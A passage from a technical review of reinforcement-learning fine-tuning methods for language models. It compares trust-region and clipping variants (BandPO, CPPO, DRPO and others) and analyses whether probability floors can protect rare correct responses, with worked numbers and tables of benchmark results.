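A rare action can also lose probability when a common one gains it. In the earlier three-action example, the runner-up starts at 0.90, and neither the total variation limit nor ratio clipping stops updates from raising it to 0.999. The KL limit stops these updates once the runner-up reaches about 0.97, which leaves around 0.03 for the other two actions. This protects only their combined probability, and the protection weakens as the common action's starting probability rises. If that action starts at 0.99, the KL limit lets the combined probability of the others fall from 0.01 to 0.000025.

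### BandPO's results

Li and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems. The table gives Pass@32, averaged over three competitions. For the last column, they loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match DAPO's.

| Model | Equal limits | Higher upper limit | BandPO | BandPO, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.4 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.6 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
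| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.0 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 66.0 |

BandPO had the highest score for every model, but it led clipping with a higher upper limit by less than half a point on the two largest models. Its 3.7-point lead on the 1.5B model came almost entirely from one competition, where the difference was about three problems out of 30. Li and colleagues repeated each experiment three times but don't report how much the results varied.

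The loosened version did worse in all four cases. This fits the argument above that limiting how far a common token can rise preserves the alternatives, although most of the differences are small. BandPO also kept entropy higher. On the 3B model, entropy settled at about 0.2, compared with 0.02 under equal limits.

If loose lower limits were making rare correct answers disappear, we might expect a larger KL threshold to reduce Pass@32. The 7B model's score did fall, from 69.4 to 67.1 to 64.7, as the threshold rose from 0.03 to 0.05 to 0.10. The 3B model showed no such trend, scoring 40.1, 42.0 and 40.0. A larger threshold also loosens the upper limits, so these results don't isolate the effect of the lower ones.

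### Penalising the variance of the ratio

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces clipping with a penalty on the variance of the probability ratio. The justification is that several divergences look the same for small changes. KL divergence in either direction is roughly half the variance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, is roughly an eighth of it. The objective for each sample is

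r × A − λ((r − 1)² − δ),

where training raises λ when the variance exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise.

The push on a sampled token is proportional to r × (A − 2λ(r − 1)), so it reaches zero at r = 1 + A/(2λ). With λ = 1, a token with A = 1 stops rising at 1.5 times its old probability, and a token with A = −1 stops falling at half its old probability. Unlike clipping, the penalty pulls a token back if it has moved past this point.

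However, the approximation breaks down for large changes to rare actions. The variance is twice the chi-squared penalty described earlier, measured against the old policy, so it also barely penalises the loss of a rare action. An action that rises from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 9.8 to the variance, whereas one that falls from 0.001 to zero adds only 0.001. An action that isn't sampled gets no direct push. The method therefore restores rare actions slowly, like ratio clipping, and protects them weakly, like a limit on total variation.

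The paper reports average gains in single-attempt accuracy of up to 17% over clipping-based methods on mathematics problems. It also reports that its method uses about half as many generated responses when it reuses old data.

### Criticisms of DPPO

Two papers from June 2026 criticise DPPO. Xiangxin Zhou, one of DPPO's authors, co-wrote both.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the same threshold at every position. A change to an early token affects everything generated after it, so their version of the bound weights each token's divergence in proportion to the number of tokens still to come. A fixed threshold also does not account for how far the earlier part of the response has already drifted.

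CPPO makes two changes. It raises the threshold gradually from δ at the first token to 1.25δ at the last, and it sets a budget for the average divergence of all the tokens so far. Suppose δ is 0.15, the budget is 0.015 per token and the position weights are all close to 1. After 100 tokens, the budget allows a total divergence of 1.5. If the actual total is 1.6, the next token's threshold falls to 0.05.

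The table shows average accuracy over three years of the AIME competition, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Model | GRPO | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

DPPO and CPPO used the same divergence measure and the same δ, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new rules well. Shuffling the thresholds among positions made the results worse, which suggests that their order matters. Each figure is the best score a run reached on the same problems used for the final comparison, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for every method.

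CPPO tightens the theoretical bound, but not enough to make it useful. For responses of 8,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, the penalty term falls from about 2.9 million to 360,000. The budget is also based on how much probability moves, so a token with a probability of 0.001 can disappear while using very little of it.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, object to the hard mask. Once a token has crossed DPPO's threshold, its gradient drops to zero and nothing pulls it back. Their method, DRPO, instead multiplies each token's gradient by

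1 − s × |π(a) − π_old(a)|/δ,

where s is 1 if the update would move the probability further from its old value and −1 if it would move it closer. An update that moves a token away weakens as the token approaches the threshold and reverses beyond it.

The reversal never happens for a rare token with a negative advantage, because the token's probability can fall by no more than its old value. If that value is 0.001 and δ is 0.15, the multiplier never drops below 0.993. The smooth penalty therefore corrects large falls in the probabilities of common tokens but leaves rare tokens as exposed as they are under DPPO. Rare tokens are frequent enough to matter in training. In responses from a 30B model, Yao and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled.

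Across six settings, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods. Its advantage over DPPO depended partly on tuning, since raising DPPO's threshold to 0.6 made it perform about as well as DRPO in a low-precision setting.

The paper's explanation for DRPO's gains depends on some updates reversing, which can't happen with the reported δ of 12.5. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the multiplier would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08. The 12.5 may instead be the coefficient 1/(2δ) in the objective, which would make δ equal to 0.04. If it isn't, something other than reversal must explain the gains.

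### Do these experiments measure the loss of rare correct responses?

None of the main results in these five papers measure how the probability of answering each problem correctly changes between the start and end of training. Most report average accuracy, which rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, even if it can no longer solve a few others.

BandPO's Pass@32 is the nearest measure, but Li and colleagues give no scores for the models before training. Their results therefore show which method preserved more correct answers, not whether any of the models lost some. Thirty-two attempts are also too few to detect very rare correct answers. If correct responses have a total probability of 0.001, 32 attempts have only a 3.2% chance of producing one, so losing them completely would hardly change the score.

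DPPO's stability test gives some indirect evidence. The starting model could solve all 1,460 problems, so an accuracy close to 100% means the trained policy could still solve nearly all of them. But the rewards depended only on whether the answer was right, so the test provides little evidence about the runner-up effect. That effect could occur in the experiments with a learned reward model, but for those Qi and colleagues report the reward and the AlpacaEval win rate, and both could rise while the best responses became too rare to sample.

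## Can a probability floor be used in a language model?

A training program can put a floor under the probability of each token, or it can draw a fixed share of its responses from the reference policy. It cannot apply the truncation operator to whole responses, because it would have to examine every possible response. Both workable methods give weaker protection than the theoretical guarantee. A floor on token probabilities guarantees almost nothing about the probability of a long response. Sampling from the reference policy keeps good responses in the data, but the policy cannot always learn from them.

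### Why truncation cannot cover whole responses

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁷⁶ responses of exactly 1,000 tokens. A language model can compute the probability of any one of them, but truncation requires a list of every response below its floor, the total probability needed to raise them to their floors, and the response with the largest probability ratio to the reference. Sampling can't supply the list because samples almost never contain the responses that need raising.

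Truncation also changes the logit of each low-probability action separately, but a language model has no separate logit for each response. Training can only change the model's weights, which changes the probabilities of many other responses too.

Even if a computer could do all this, the floor would be too low to be useful. The condition that protects the donor limits τ to roughly the smallest probability the reference gives any response. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a reference probability of 0.001, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and τ can be no higher than about that.

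Tiapkin and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier policy gradient method for preference games. That method needs actions drawn uniformly at random, which they call impractical when the actions are sentences.

### Floors on single tokens

A language model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary before it samples one, so a program can find the low-probability tokens at each step. Running the reference model on the same text lets the program calculate the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token.

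Even a tiny uniform floor does a lot of damage. A floor of 10⁻⁷ on each of 150,000 tokens reserves 1.5% of the probability at every step. A 1,000-token answer would then contain about 15 tokens drawn from the floor on average, nearly all of them nonsense in context, and only about three answers in ten million would contain none. To keep 99% of 1,000-token answers free of such tokens, the floor would have to be about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, and a useful token at that floor would be sampled about once in 15 billion visits to its context.

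A floor of τ times the reference probability is much safer. The floors at each step add up to τ, and most of that goes to tokens that are likely under the reference model. With τ = 0.01, a 1,000-token answer would contain at most about ten tokens drawn from the floor, and many of those would already have been likely under the policy.

As with ratio clipping, reductions in the probability of single tokens multiply over a response. A floor of τ times the reference probability on each token guarantees a response of T tokens only τ^T of its reference probability. At τ = 0.01 and T = 200, that is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. To guarantee that a 200-token response keeps half of its reference probability, τ would have to be 0.9965, which lets the policy move only 0.35% of the probability at each token.

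The worst case occurs only when every token is at its floor. If training has pushed only three tokens to their floors, such as those that determine the method of proof, and the rest are as likely as before, the response keeps 0.01³, or one millionth, of its reference probability. A token floor is therefore more useful when a few early choices separate good responses from common ones.

Truncating each token's distribution can also lower the regularised objective unless τ is very small. Suppose the finished response earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest KL divergence that the policy can accumulate over the rest of a response. Moving probability δ to other tokens can then cost up to δ(1 + βD), so the earlier argument requires

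τ ≤ exp(−1/β − D).

At β = 0.5 and D = 10, this is 6 × 10⁻⁶. The donor condition may be even stricter, because it limits τ to about the reference probability of the least likely token in the vocabulary. The token with the largest ratio may itself be very rare and have almost no probability to transfer. A trainer could take the probability from the most likely token instead, or mix the two distributions, but the proof would no longer apply.

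### Drawing whole responses from the reference

Mixing also works for whole responses. If a share τ of responses comes from the reference policy, each response y has probability at least τπ_ref(y), whatever its length. The table compares this floor with the two token floors for a 200-token response. The token floors in the table are also mixtures, with a fixed share of tokens drawn from the floor distribution.

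| Method | Guaranteed probability of a given response | Effect on samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform floor of 10⁻⁷ per token | 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰ | 95% of responses contain a random token |
| Ratio floor of 0.01 per token | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ × its reference probability | About two tokens per response come from the reference |
| 1% of responses from the reference | 0.01 × its reference probability | 1% of responses are no better than the reference |

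Sampling from the mixture keeps good responses in the samples, but it doesn't keep their probabilities under the policy from collapsing. Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.01 under the reference and has fallen to 10⁻⁶ under the trained policy. If the reference has weight τ = 0.01 in the mixture, the response appears about once in 10,000 samples instead of once in a million. But an unbiased estimate of the policy's gradient has to weight each appearance by the ratio of the policy's probability to the mixture's, which is about 0.01 here. The response appears 100 times as often, but each appearance counts a hundredth as much, so its expected contribution to the gradient is as small as before.

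A floor built into the model's output layer has a similar problem. Once truncation holds a token at its floor, a small change in the token's own logit does not change its probability. The theoretical operator avoids this by writing the new probability back into the logits, which a language model could only imitate by training its weights further.

Preference losses can avoid the weighting, because DPO strongly pushes up a winning reference response however rare it has become. But it pushes down a losing one just as strongly, which can cause squeezing. Mixed sampling therefore works best with a loss that stops pushing down rejected responses once they are rare.

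### What SpannerSampling truncates

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use truncated softmax policies that run on whole responses. They truncate the estimated rewards to stop probabilities from rising too far.

The SpannerSampling algorithm is designed to find the KL-regularised optimum using few reward labels. It assumes that reward differences are linear in d known features of each response. In the first phase, it draws pairs of responses from the reference policy and obtains labels only for pairs whose feature difference is unlike those of the pairs already labelled. The labelled set, called a spanner, stays small however many pairs the algorithm examines, so extra computation does not require extra labels.

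In the second phase, each round fits a reward model to all the labels so far. It then draws one response y′ from the reference and a second response y from

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(f(y)/β).

Here f(y) is the estimated reward of y minus that of y′ if the spanner covers the comparison well, and is truncated to zero otherwise. Without the truncation, an error in the estimated reward of an unfamiliar response could inflate that response's weight enormously.

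Let C be the largest ratio of any response's probability under the regularised optimum to its probability under the reference. Foster and colleagues show that, for most prompts and choices of y′, truncation keeps the sampling policy's ratio to the reference within a constant factor of C. This makes rejection sampling possible:

1. Draw a batch of responses from the reference and average exp(f/β) over them. Call the result Z.
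2. Draw a new response y from the reference and accept it with probability exp(f(y)/β)/(ZM), where M is a limit on the ratio.
3. Repeat until a response is accepted. After a set number of failures, return a fresh draw from the reference.

Suppose the reference gives the better of two responses a probability of 0.1, f is 1 for that response and 0 for the other, and β = 0.5. Then Z is 1.64 and the largest ratio is 4.5. With M = 4.5, the program always accepts the better response and accepts the other 13.5% of the time. It accepts 22% of all draws. The better response makes up 45% of those accepted, which is exactly its probability under the target policy. The program does not have to list the possible responses.

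The algorithm sets M to about 59C. With C = 10 and 1,000 rounds, each round uses about 20,000 draws to estimate Z and, on average, several hundred more to accept a response.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with rewards up to R and a target error ε no larger than β, the guarantees are:

- d²R²/(βε) reward labels, a number that does not depend on C, and
- C × (R²/β²) × (number of labels)² samples from the reference.

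For 100 features, R = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, this comes to a million labels and 10¹⁴ × C samples. Generating each response from the finished policy also takes about C more samples.

None of this puts a useful floor under the probability of an unfamiliar response. Its weight stays at the reference value, but its probability falls if the weights of familiar responses grow. If nearly all familiar responses have estimated rewards 0.5 higher than a poor y′, then at β = 0.1 an unfamiliar response ends with about 1/148 of its reference probability. Reference responses stay in the data because one response in each exploratory pair comes from the reference.

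Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that accesses the model only by sampling. On some problem with rewards on a scale of 1 and enough features, the algorithm needs at least about C or exp(1/(2β)) samples, whichever is smaller, unless it labels at least an eighth of all possible responses. A floor relative to the reference cannot remove this requirement, because it preserves the reference's coverage without improving it.

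A second result is that no algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies can be efficient in both labels and computation, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems holds. Mixing in whole responses from the reference policy doesn't avoid this limit, because the reference is also a linear softmax policy. SpannerSampling avoids it by filtering reference samples before requesting labels and by truncating rewards.

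Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, C can be as large as 2^T even if the optimal policy at most doubles each token's probability. For 200 tokens, that is about 10⁶⁰. A multi-turn version of SpannerSampling replaces C with the largest probability ratio for a single token. It assumes that the optimal policy is a linear softmax at every token, and Foster and colleagues describe its guarantee as a proof of concept.

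### The trimmed simplex

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use a true floor, but mainly to keep their mathematics well behaved. They describe training as a flow of probability among all S possible reasoning traces, and assume that projection or clipping keeps the policy inside a trimmed simplex, the set of policies that give every trace a probability of at least δ. This set is empty if δ exceeds 1/S, which is about 10⁻⁵¹⁷⁶ for responses of up to 1,000 tokens.

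They also work out the floor that remains after clipping at a threshold δ* and renormalising. In the worst case it is

δ*/(1 + (S − 1)δ*).

When the policy chooses among S = 150,000 possible next tokens, a threshold of 10⁻⁷ gives a floor of 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ after renormalising, so renormalising hardly matters. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ gives a floor of only 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability of a token that was almost certain falls to 6%. If the threshold is applied to whole responses instead, any value that a computer would normally store would make the policy almost uniform over all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish.

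A strong enough entropy bonus can keep a policy inside the trimmed simplex without clipping, but the guaranteed floor is again tiny. With scores between −1 and 1 and a bonus weight of 0.1, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ divided by S.

The experiments use 12 artificial traces, eight of them correct, and clip probabilities at 10⁻¹² to keep logarithms finite. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, still collapsed onto one trace almost immediately. GRPO rewarded all correct traces equally, but sampling noise alone gave one of them most of the probability after a median of about 4,700 steps with batches of 16. Those steps drew about 75,000 samples, so a trace with probability 10⁻¹² had almost no chance of appearing.

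### A minimum probability that does not help exploration

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a minimum probability in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, but only in a proof. They study INPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy and trains on the winners. They construct a problem on which INPO fails, and have to check that the problem satisfies their assumptions. One assumption is that the probabilities any two policies under consideration give to the same response differ by at most a factor of exp(V/β), where V is a constant.

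The problem has three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c are evenly matched. The reference policy assigns probability ε = exp(−1/(4β)) to each of a and c, and the rest to b. Nan and colleagues show that if all probabilities are at least ε⁵ before an exact update, they all remain so afterwards. The Nash policy satisfies the same lower bound, so the assumption holds with V = 5/4. No step of the algorithm enforces this bound.

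INPO fails anyway, because until it samples a or c, its data contain only comparisons of b with itself. Every policy fits those equally well, so training may return the reference each time. At β = 0.01, ε is about 10⁻¹¹, and with 90% probability INPO can still be at the reference after 1.8 billion pairs. While it is there, the ratio of its policy to the reference is exactly 1, so a ratio floor would never act. With a uniform floor of 0.01, INPO would sample a within about 100 samples, but only because there are three responses rather than 10⁵¹⁷⁶.

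The proposed remedy, ENPO, searches for opposing policies about which the existing data provide little information, and samples from them. It also adds a supervised term on the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update small. Its guaranteed bound does not grow exponentially in 1/β.

### Experiments with language models

Tiapkin and colleagues, Foster and colleagues, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, and Nan and colleagues do not report training a language model with an explicit floor on the policy's probabilities, so the case for one in these works is theoretical. Other teams may have tried it.

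The closest example to a probability floor in a language model is XPO, an exploratory form of online DPO that Nan and colleagues used as a baseline. For each prompt, they drew eight responses from the current policy and eight from the reference, so the combined sampling distribution gave every response at least half its reference probability. However, XPO's loss also includes a term that lowers the probability of reference responses.

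All methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, XPO raised the win rate from 34.8% to 47.1%. INPO, which used no reference samples, reached 53.7%. The methods differ in too many ways for this result to be evidence against reference sampling.

DENPO, a practical version of ENPO, scored 58.3% at the largest step size, where INPO fell to 30.2%, below the starting model. This suggests that the two additions make large steps safer. The scores don't measure whether the model can still produce rare good responses.

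### Floors also preserve unwanted responses

A floor applies to bad responses as well as good ones. If the reference gives a harmful response a probability of 0.01, a response-level floor with τ = 0.01 keeps its probability at 0.0001 or more, however strongly the reward penalises it. Over a million such requests, the model would give that response at least 100 times on average.

The KL penalty already preserves some of this probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the regularised optimum could reduce the harmful response's probability to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, while the floor would keep it more than 200 times higher. A threshold low enough for the improvement guarantee would not keep the harmful response any more likely than it is at the optimum, but it would also give good responses only weak protection.

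Token floors are no more selective, because harmful responses consist mostly of ordinary words. If the reference model has a 1% chance of starting its answer to a dangerous request by agreeing, a ratio floor of 0.01 keeps that chance at or above 0.01%. Once the model has agreed, the rest of the harmful answer may follow with high probability.

With mixed sampling, a trainer can drop the reference share before deployment, so the floor affects only the training data. A trainer can also discard reference responses that a safety classifier flags, though this also removes any good responses the classifier flags by mistake.

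Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a similar filter for their diversity term. They point out that an entropy bonus preserves incorrect traces along with correct ones. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for correctness, each incorrect trace is about 22,000 times less likely than a correct one at the optimum, but incorrect traces are still more likely in total if there are more than 22,000 times as many of them. Their alternative penalises similarity only among traces that a checker has marked correct. A floor could follow the same rule on mathematics problems, where a checker exists. On open-ended requests, the trainer would need to know which rare responses are good, and rarity isn't evidence that a response is good.
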